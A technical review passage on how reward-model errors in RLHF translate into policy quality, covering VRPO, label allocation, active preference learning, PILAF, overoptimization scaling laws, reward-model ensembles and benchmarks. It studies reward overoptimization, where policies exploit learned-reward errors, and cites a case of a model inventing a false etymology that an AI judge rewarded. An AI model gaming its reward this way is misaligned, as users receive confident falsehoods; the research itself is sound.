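The bias is small, but it affects the average gap at the same order as the variance, so leaving it out causes an error that does not become relatively smaller as n grows. The floor is not zero either, although Ye and colleagues say that it is when the model is correct. Compared with always giving the better response, the KL penalty alone costs 0.13 in plain reward here. (The figures are calculated here.)

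The variance term can also have the opposite sign. When the optimal policy gives the better response less than half of the time, symmetric errors raise average plain reward, so a less variable estimator has a larger expected gap in plain reward.

### The fallback without condition (B2)

In the supplement to their paper, Ye and colleagues offer a substitute, Theorem 3′, that does not need (B2). They add the first-order term to the formula and claim that its absolute value is no larger for VRPO than for the usual estimate. They write the term as tr(MV), where V is the covariance of the estimate and M is now a fixed matrix that depends on the curvature of the loss and the slope of J. They then infer that tr(MV) is closer to zero for VRPO because its V is smaller.

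This does not follow if M has both positive and negative eigenvalues. For example, if M = diag(1, −1) and V = diag(1, 1), the trace of MV is 0 because the two parameters' contributions cancel. Reducing V to diag(1, 0) removes the second parameter's negative contribution, so the trace rises to 1. With a single parameter, M is a number and the inference is valid.

Three other problems remain even if the first-order term shrinks. If the term is negative, it was reducing the gap, so moving it towards zero makes the average policy worse. Dropping (B2) removes the guarantee that −∇²J(θ̄) has no negative eigenvalues, and the proof uses that guarantee to show that the variance term falls. Finally, the derivation of the bias replaces the slope of the loss with its expected value. In a misspecified model, random variation in that slope is correlated with the estimation error, which adds a bias of the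 same order, 1/n.

VRPO reduces the estimator's asymptotic variance around θ̄ when the primary model is misspecified, provided the reference policy is known and the auxiliary model is accurate. This makes the result of fine-tuning more predictable, because to first order the gap's variance across datasets is gᵀVg, where g is the slope of the gap at θ̄ and V is the estimator's covariance matrix. A smaller V cannot increase this variance.

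Lowering the *average* gap requires stronger conditions. If the model is correct and regularized value is the measure, the value has zero slope at θ̄ and curves downwards, so any reduction in variance improves the policy on average. But VRPO has no variance to remove when the model is correct. If the model is misspecified, θ̄ must be the best parameter for the chosen measure of value, or close enough to it that the first-order term is negligible, and the value must curve downwards there.

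Even under those conditions, the improvement may be tiny. In the three-response example with 1,000 labelled pairs, VRPO with a perfect auxiliary model would lower the variance term by about 0.0001, while the floor is 0.13. The remainder in Theorem 6.3 may be larger than such a gain. Ignoring constants, the remainder is √(d/n) times the variance term, or about 16% of it with 4,096 features and 170,000 comparisons.

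### Experiments with VRPO

Ye and colleagues first tested VRPO on film reviews from the IMDb dataset, where they knew the true preferences. A fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B wrote two continuations for each of 250,000 five-word openings. The true reward was a sentiment classifier's probability that a continuation was positive, and the preference labels followed the Bradley–Terry model.

VRPO reached an average reward of about 0.95 out of 1 for most sampling temperatures (which set how random the model's output is) when the reference policy was correct and the auxiliary model gave the true preference probabilities. The reward was between 0.8 and 0.95 when only one of the two was correct, and below 0.8 when both were wrong. This pattern is consistent with double robustness. The test was harsh because the wrong auxiliary model reversed every true preference probability.

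The same experiment is harder to reconcile with the variance theory. VRPO outperformed DPO even when its auxiliary model was built from DPO's estimated reward, a setting in which the theory predicts no asymptotic advantage. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences badly. At β = 0.1, DPO's policy stayed much closer to the reference policy than VRPO's, so they also ran DPO at β = 0.05 and 0.02. VRPO still earned more reward at comparable or lower KL divergence. Two methods with the same β and the same limiting parameter should reach similar policies with enough data and full optimization, so the difference probably comes from how training went.

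The experiment on human preferences used Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was better. The ranges below cover the sampling temperatures tested.

| Method | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| VRPO | Model before preference fine-tuning | 92–95% |
| VRPO | DPO | 78–81% |
| VRPO | Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels | 53–64% |
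| PPO with a VRPO reward model | PPO with a standard reward model | 48–64% |
| GRPO with a VRPO reward model | GRPO with a standard reward model | 52–77% |

On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of responses to instructions, VRPO scored 93.8%, against 90.9% for a competing method. Its gains were modest when a one-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a wrong reference policy. They used a public model that its developers had trained only on summaries people wrote or preferred.

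VRPO's large margin over DPO is weak evidence for variance reduction, because Dr. DPO came much closer to VRPO without a variance correction. According to the earlier version of the paper, VRPO also used the hinge loss on this dataset because the usual loss made its gradients explode. In a misspecified model, changing the loss changes the parameter that the estimate converges to. DPO with the hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the hinge loss alone does not explain the margin, but VRPO still differs from ordinary DPO in both the loss and the correction.

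The PPO comparison is more informative, since the two policies differ only in how the reward model was trained. VRPO had a smaller advantage there, and at temperature zero it lost slightly, with a 48% win rate.

The automatic judge may also have rewarded length. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o-mini preferred more detailed summaries even when the details were irrelevant, so they told it to prefer shorter ones. For dialogues, they asked only which response was more helpful. In one published example, a user points out that Facebook's new name is Meta. The DPO model's response agrees in a few short sentences. The VRPO model's response adds the false claim that "meta" is the Greek word for metamorphosis (it means "after" or "beyond"), and the judge prefers this response for its background information.

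None of these experiments measures both sampling variance and the gap. Measuring both would require refitting each method on many independently collected datasets and recording the spread of the estimates and the value of the resulting policies. A higher win rate for one method's trained models could come from a less variable estimate, an estimate that converges to a better parameter, or more successful optimization, and the win rate alone can't distinguish between them.

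### Spending a fixed number of samples

Instead of correcting the loss, developers can decide where to spend their labels. Liu solves an exact version of this problem for the multi-step setting in which a simulator supplies random transitions. Each combination z of situation and action has a weight c_z, which combines how noisy its transitions are with how strongly an error there affects the value of the policy. If a share w_z of T samples goes to combination z, the expected gap in regularized value is approximately

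(1/2βT)·Σ_z c_z/w_z.

The best shares are proportional to √c_z, because an additional sample at z reduces the sum in proportion to c_z/w_z², and at the optimum this reduction must be the same for every z. Theorem 4 shows that this allocation is asymptotically the best possible in the worst case over problems close to the true one, even among methods that choose each sample after seeing the earlier ones. The allocation has the same form as Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a survey sample between groups.

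The square root is essential. Suppose two combinations have weights 9 and 1. Equal shares give a sum of 20, while shares proportional to the square roots of the weights, 75% and 25%, give 16. Shares proportional to the weights themselves, 90% and 10%, give 20 again. For any set of weights, allocating samples in proportion to weight is no better than allocating them equally, because the estimates for low-weight combinations become too uncertain.

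Liu compared the optimal allocation with equal sampling on three simulated problems, using 3,000 datasets for each design. The expected gap under equal sampling was 2.57, 2.23 and 1.52 times as large as under the optimal allocation, and the formula predicted ratios of 2.50, 2.19 and 1.50. The gain is greatest when most of the loss comes from a few noisy transitions that the optimal policy visits often.

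The weights depend on the unknown problem, so Liu suggests estimating them from a pilot sample as a next step.

The same calculation applies to preference labels in a simple case. Return to the reward with one feature for including an example and one for being in verse, whose variances under π* are 0.25 and about 0.01. Suppose every comparison is nearly a tie and differs in only one feature, by 1. To minimize the expected gap, 83% of labels should go to comparisons about examples. With 1,000 labels and β = 0.5, the expected gap is then 0.0014, compared with 0.0021 for an equal split. The equal split would need 45% more labels to do as well. (This application is worked out here.)

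### Choosing comparisons and annotators

Active learning applies this idea to human feedback by using the labels collected so far to choose the next query. Liu and colleagues, who model annotators with different reliability, choose the comparison and the annotator together. At each step, their algorithm selects the available combination of response pair and annotator that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. It then collects the label, refits the reward and repeats.

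Maximizing the determinant is called D-optimal design. It minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. For a comparison with feature difference z and an annotator with reliability b, the determinant increases by the factor

1 + b²σ′(b·θ̂ᵀz)·zᵀS⁻¹z,

where S is the information collected so far. The term zᵀS⁻¹z is large when earlier comparisons say little about the direction z, and b²σ′ measures how informative the annotator's answer would be.

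The most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. If the true reward difference is 2, b²σ′ is 0.105 for an annotator with b = 1 and only 0.071 for one with b = 2. The more reliable annotator nearly always chooses the better response, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. Liu and colleagues prove the general point and suggest that developers should not rely only on lawyers to compare answers about law. But their proof supports a narrower conclusion, that occasional mistakes reveal the size of a difference if developers know how often the annotator makes them.

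In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is D-optimal, meaning that no other choice of comparisons and annotators gives it a smaller determinant. The determinant reflects the errors in all the weights together, but the policy may depend on some weights much more than others. In the example with two features, D-optimal design splits the labels equally between them, although a mistake about verse has little effect on the policy. An advantage of D-optimal design is that it does not depend on the units of the features, unlike a design that minimizes the total variance.

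Liu and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic policy based on the selected data has a plain-reward gap of order 1/√T after T labels, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound depends on how precisely the data determine the value of the optimal policy's responses. Minimizing the determinant does not necessarily minimize the uncertainty in that value, and they say only that it typically reduces the gap.

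Their simulation is more useful here than the VRPO experiments because it measures both the variance of the estimate and the gap. It has five features, 20 annotators and 10,000 candidate comparisons, with 1,000 labelled for each method.

| Method | Determinant of the covariance, relative to the full method | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses comparisons and annotators | 1 | 1.25 |
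| Chooses comparisons only | 7 | 1.48 |
| Chooses annotators only | 459 | 2.16 |
| Chooses both at random | 33,900 | 3.30 |

The full method also had the smallest gap in plain reward. The determinant makes the improvement look larger than it is because it multiplies the variances in five directions. A factor of 33,900 corresponds to a factor of about 8 in variance per direction, or 2.8 in standard deviation, which is close to the ratio of the average errors. The estimates were still poor. The true weight vector has length 1.12, so setting every weight to zero would have given a smaller average error than the best method.

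Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on features from Gemma-7b-it, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with 5,000 labels from the PRISM dataset. Each reward model chose among two to four existing responses, and they averaged the scores people had given the chosen responses. When the algorithm selected labels in batches of 50, the full method averaged 69.7 and random selection 68.7. With batches of 100, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. These differences are statistically significant but small. Choosing comparisons alone averaged 68.4 with both batch sizes, slightly worse than random selection, although it had greatly reduced the variance in the simulation. With 3,072 features and only 5,000 labels, the large-sample theory may not apply.

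### Matching the labels to the policy's objective

*PILAF* starts from the policy rather than the precision of the weights. Its sampling rule sometimes draws both responses from the current policy π_θ. Otherwise it draws one from a policy tilted towards high estimated rewards, proportional to π_θ·exp(r_θ), and the other from a policy tilted towards low estimated rewards, proportional to π_θ·exp(−r_θ). In DPO, the tilted policies are π_θ multiplied or divided by (π_θ/π_ref)^β, so at β = 0.1 they differ only slightly from the current policy.

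The probability of using the tilted versions, together with a weight on each prompt, makes the effective frequency of a pair proportional to

π_θ(y)·π_θ(y′)·(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the difference between the two estimated rewards. The last factor is exactly 1/σ′(Δ). Compared with ordinary sampling from the policy, pairs with a difference of 2 therefore appear 2.4 times as often as ties, and pairs with a difference of 4 appear 14 times as often. These are the same factors by which such labels are less informative than labels on ties. (The derivation follows from the paper's formulas.)

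When the model is correct, cancelling the slope σ′ makes the information matrix proportional to the curvature of the regularized value, so the estimate is most precise in the directions where errors reduce that value most. When the model is misspecified, cancelling the slope makes the gradients of the likelihood and the regularized value match up to a factor and a second-order error, as Theorem 4.1 of *PILAF* states and as Shi and colleagues found for online DPO. If the sampling policy stays up to date, the limiting parameter should therefore be close to the best one, which lowers the error floor as well as the variance.

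However, proportional information does not minimize the expected gap. In the example with the two features, it would give 96% of the labels to comparisons about examples. As with the weights of 9 and 1, this allocation is no better than an equal split, and the square-root rule beats both. This comparison is this report's own, not the paper's. The paper describes its scheme as optimal, but its theorems concern the alignment of the two objectives, not minimizing the gap for a given number of labels. The scheme's practical advantage is that developers can sample from the policy instead of estimating a weight for every feature.

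The experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B using preference labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. *PILAF* reports higher reward and lower KL divergence than the other sampling methods tested. It also reports that the method cut labelling and computing costs by more than 40% when training alternated between collecting data and running DPO. The results do not show how well the method works with human annotators, who may disagree or contradict themselves.

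We suggest that developers could, in principle, combine this kind of sampling with VRPO. VRPO needs a known distribution of pairs, and *PILAF* provides one. *PILAF*'s sampling also brings θ̄ close to the best parameter for regularized value, which is roughly the condition under which lower variance improves the average policy of a misspecified model. VRPO's fresh pairs would have to come from the same sampling rule as the labelled ones, or the correction would no longer have mean zero.

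## What experiments with language models show

To test how reward errors affect a policy, researchers need to know the true reward, but they can't observe the reward behind human preferences. Most experiments therefore replace human annotators with a large reward model and treat its scores as the true reward. Researchers label comparisons with the large model, train a smaller reward model on those labels, optimize a policy against the smaller model, and then score the policy's responses with the large one.

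### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the version of this design that later studies follow. Their "gold" reward was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out a tenth for validation, and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using PPO or best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses.

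As the policy moved away from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. This pattern is called overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d·(a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are fitted coefficients. For best-of-N the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles both the highest achievable reward and the distance d at which further optimization starts to do harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

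Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in true reward. In the earlier best-of-16 calculation, which assumed such errors, the true reward always rose with the score. Gao and colleagues derive the same relationship and conclude that real errors must violate the assumptions behind it. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

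Larger reward models had a smaller b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward, but a and b showed no clear trend. Training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once, while using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, so the reward models trained on small datasets were limited by too little information rather than too few training steps.

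Gao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's validation loss predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They expected two reward models with the same validation loss to be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. A likely reason is that the validation pairs came from the initial policy, while best-of-1,000 sampling selects responses that are rare in such pairs.

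"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty made little difference in its PPO runs. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings, according to the paper, and the other runs used no penalty. The PPO curves therefore show policies at successive points in training, not the optimal policies for a series of penalties.

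*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. *RePO* (2025) reports that the curve also fits well with the average reward margin instead of d. The two-coefficient curve is a useful description of a rise and fall, but because it fits such different quantities, it is weak evidence about the cause.

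### How the peak grows with more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how results depend on the amount of reward-model training data, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not summarize. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached at any N.

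For the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Linear fits in log n, √n and n explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. These results support slow growth but barely distinguish √(log n) from log n, although the results for the two larger models supported √(log n) more clearly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log n) by only 40%, and doubling 300,000 raises it by less than 3%.

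A second set of runs used labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The fit in √(log n) fell to 94.7–96.3%, and log n fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

The form √(log n) comes from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Comparisons then provide no information about unlabelled responses. Since n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, a policy can at best choose the best of those that suit the prompt. If p is the share of responses that suit a prompt and K is the allowed KL divergence, the gain over the reference policy is at most

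σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

More labels help here by enlarging the set of responses to choose from. With a linear reward, by contrast, labels on some responses determine the rewards of others. The gain then levels off at that of the true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/n in regularized value. All four curves that Aouad and colleagues compared grow without limit, so their experiment does not test whether the gain levels off. (This comparison between the two theories is made here, not in their paper.)

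Two features of the design also limit what a developer can conclude from the trend. The larger datasets had more prompts, not more labels per prompt, so prompt variety increased along with n. And Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best N, which a developer cannot do.

### What disagreement between reward models measures

Developers can't observe the reward error, but they can train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. This is the most common way to measure a reward's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for doing so. Some other methods predict the noise in the labels, which is different from uncertainty about the reward. For example, if annotators split evenly over 10,000 labels for one pair of responses, each label is as unpredictable as possible, but the reward difference is known to within about 0.02.

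Disagreement among reward models reflects sampling variance only if the models are trained on different data. Suppose the true reward difference for a pair is 1, but 100 annotators happen to split 68 to 32. Every model that exactly fits these labels estimates the difference as 0.75, so the models all agree and all have the same error of 0.25. If each model were instead trained on a bootstrap sample, which draws 100 labels at random with replacement from the original 100, their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, close to the true sampling error of about 0.23.

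Resampling cannot reveal bias, because every model is fitted to labels from the same source and has the same limitations. Take the earlier example in which a linear reward rates three responses and annotators compare only responses 0 and 1. With 10,000 labels, bootstrapped models would all rate response 2 about 2 points above response 0, with a standard deviation of 0.045. The true difference is 0.5. Even if developers subtracted ten standard deviations from each response's score, response 2 would still come first. (Both examples are worked out here.)

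*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) draws the same distinction for groups of automatic judges, whose disagreement can reveal errors specific to one judge but not errors they share. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of averaging. If k models have errors with variance v and correlation ρ, their average has error variance v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6v, and no number of models reduces it below 0.5v.

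*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that optimizing a policy against one reward model does not improve its score under another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when the members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. No ensemble eliminated the problem, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of response.

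The members of many ensembles share most of their network to save memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on one shared 2-billion-parameter model with the same data, and the variance of their scores for a preferred response still ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may be harmless, because output layers whose scores differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same policy. The variance of the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt would be more informative.

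Sharing parameters among ensemble members can also hide uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a robotics model whose five ensemble members share 89% of their parameters. All five take the same internal state as input, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about that state.

### Penalizing uncertain rewards

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two common ways to use an ensemble of reward models pessimistically during training. One gives each response the lowest score from any member, which can be too cautious. The other subtracts a multiple of the variance between members from their average score. Taking the lowest score works properly only if the members' scores share the same baseline. If one member scores everything 5 points lower than the others, the lowest score always comes from that member,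 and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

Running several large reward models during training is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, estimate uncertainty from a single one. Let e be the vector that the reward model computes for a response just before its output layer. Their measure is

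U = c·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all labelled responses.

The constant c sets the width of the confidence interval, and λ is a small number that makes M invertible. U is large when e points in a direction that is rare among the labelled responses. Once M⁻¹ is available, calculating U for a new response takes little compute.

In Theorem 3.1, Zhang and colleagues state that, with high probability, the reward error is at most U plus a constant. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, an infinitely wide network and a condition on the network's gradients (a positive definite neural tangent kernel). They drop the constant because it is the same for every response. However, the constant is only an upper limit on the error that U leaves out. That error can vary between responses within the limit, and this variation changes the policy.

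U can also be too small because M counts individual responses, although labels provide information only about differences. Suppose every labelled response is polite. The sum in M then contains many observations of politeness, so U is small in that direction, but no label shows how much annotators value politeness over rudeness. A matrix built from feature differences, like the one Zhu and colleagues use, would leave the uncertainty in that direction large. (This objection is worked out here.)

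Zhang and colleagues then train the policy against the least favourable output weights in a confidence region, and measure its reward relative to a set of reference responses. If g is the policy's average e minus the average e of the reference responses, using these weights lowers the policy's estimated advantage by c·√(gᵀM⁻¹g). The lowered estimate has the same form as the lower confidence bound of Zhu and colleagues.

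Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty is less cautious than penalizing each response separately, because it depends on the average response. Suppose half of a policy's responses deviate from the reference average in one direction and half deviate equally in the opposite direction. The deviations cancel in g, so an error in the output weight for that direction does not change the policy's average reward, and the penalty is zero. Separate penalties would still lower the score of every response.

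In tests with a gold reward, U increased along with the difference between the learned and gold rewards during PPO. Zhang and colleagues also report better policies than with PPO alone on Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries, based on human-assisted evaluation. The increase in U doesn't show which kind of error it detects, since sampling error and bias can both grow as a policy moves away from its data.

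### Benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, the share of test cases in which it ranks the better response first. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts and checked how well a reward model's score on it predicts the results of using that model. In most of the test cases, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time in those cases.

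Reward models' benchmark scores predicted how well they performed in best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average test score was 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so the correlation among the best of them could be much lower.

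For PPO, the benchmark was mostly useful for identifying bad reward models. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Policies trained with reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all did about as well as the DPO version. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which may have hidden some differences between reward models, because overoptimization later in training would not lower the reported score.

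Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models usually had a different starting model from the policy or were trained on a different distribution of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the published model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports weaker rank correlations, 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. For the two other benchmarks it tested, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. All of these values are odd multiples of 1/35, which suggests that each one compares only six reward models. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance. (This inference is made here.)

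Best-of-N is easier to predict partly because it uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, and shows that this is not true for policies trained by gradient methods such as PPO.

### Reward spread and slow training

Gradient training changes a policy in small steps. In the simplest case the policy has a separate parameter for each response, its logit, and raising it makes the response more likely. The derivative of the average learned reward with respect to the logit of response y is

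π(y)·(r̂(y) − the policy's average of r̂).

If all the responses a policy is likely to give have nearly the same learned reward, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes the policy, even if the small differences in reward rank the responses perfectly. The variance of the learned reward over the policy's responses, called the reward spread, measures how much these rewards differ.

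Razin and colleagues prove a general version for policies that generate text token by token. The time needed to raise a prompt's average reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the initial reward spread averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the spread by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true one, and for any weight on the KL penalty, including zero.

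The theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Its constant shrinks with the square of the maximum response length and with the square of how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. For a large network, the minimum time could therefore be too short to matter, so experiments are needed to determine how much reward spread matters in practice.

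A second theorem compares two reward models for training a policy with one logit per response. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly, but training with it can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. The second gives a high score to one good response and ranks almost all other pairs incorrectly. With 100 responses, it can rank as few as 2% of pairs correctly, yet training with it raises the true reward in a time inversely proportional to the good response's initial probability.

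The guarantee of fast training requires a very weak KL penalty. If the initial policy gives each of 100 responses equal probability, the theorem requires β to be below about 0.00013 (calculated for this report), while Malik and colleagues used 0.05. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy, because a reward model may give well-separated rewards to one policy's responses and nearly equal rewards to another's. This could explain why reward models built from a different starting model did badly in PPO, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

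Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a reward with perfect accuracy and low spread by shrinking the differences in the gold reward. The table includes three of the five trained models, and all the rewards are on a common scale.

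| Reward | Reward spread | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For about the first two epochs (passes over the training prompts), training on one learned reward raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards sometimes lost gold reward, and they stopped improving sooner than those trained on the gold reward.

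After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward spread and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of spread and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes partly from including the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow to optimize. Among the five trained models, spread and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so we cannot tell from those five alone which of the two mattered.

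Another experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several policies with up to 3 billion parameters. The best reward model differed between policies. Training on the reward model whose scores had the largest variance always raised its own score the most, but that model was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. Errors also add to the variance, so a large variance does not show that a reward model is good. If the true reward has a variance of 0.09 over a policy's responses, independent errors with the same variance double the total to 0.18.

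Theories that assume exact optimization already explain part of this. Accuracy depends only on the order of rewards, while the loss depends on the size of their differences, so a reward with perfect accuracy can still have a large error. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.5, estimating the true difference of 0.5 as 0.05 ranks the responses correctly. Even after full optimization, though, the policy would achieve only a fifth of the available gain in regularized value. (This figure is calculated here.)

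The gold reward has no error, so when training on it is slow, the policy falls short of π* only because training stopped too early. The quality of a partly trained policy depends on the reward spread, the optimizer and the length of training, as well as on the reward error. A noisier reward can therefore give a better policy than a more accurate reward after one epoch, but a worse one after ten.

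Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would have the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. It would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from sampled responses. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards did not change their results.

### What the experiments do not measure together

To test how reward error converts into policy loss, an experiment needs a known true reward, repeated collection of labels and a fully optimized policy. Liu's simulations had the equivalent of all three, but on small decision problems. None of these experiments with language models reports all three.

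| Experiment | Treated as the true reward | Optimization | Repeated label collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Best-of-N, and PPO measured during training | Not reported |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter reward model | Best-of-N, and exact reweighting of 8,192 responses per prompt | No, one draw of noisy labels |
| Malik and colleagues | Test scores | Best-of-16, and the best PPO checkpoint | Not reported |
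| Razin and colleagues | ArmoRM | Six epochs of policy-gradient training | Not reported |

Without repeated labels, as in the VRPO experiments, researchers cannot separate a learned reward's bias from its sampling variance. Razin and colleagues ran the optimizer several times on the same reward model, which measures the randomness of training, not the sampling variance of the reward.

Aouad and colleagues come closest to a complete test. Besides using best-of-N, they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of the learned reward, which gives the optimal KL-regularized policy on those responses without gradient training. Reweighting the same responses by the gold reward would give π*, so they could calculate the exact gap in regularized value for each reward model.

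Experiments that use a reward model to label pairs could also draw new pairs and labels 50 times and refit the reward each time. The average of the fitted rewards would show the bias, and their scatter would estimate the sampling variance to within about 20%. Training a policy with PPO on some of the same reward models would then show how much error incomplete optimization adds. This design, which is suggested here, could not measure errors that arise when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, because the labels would still come from a reward model.
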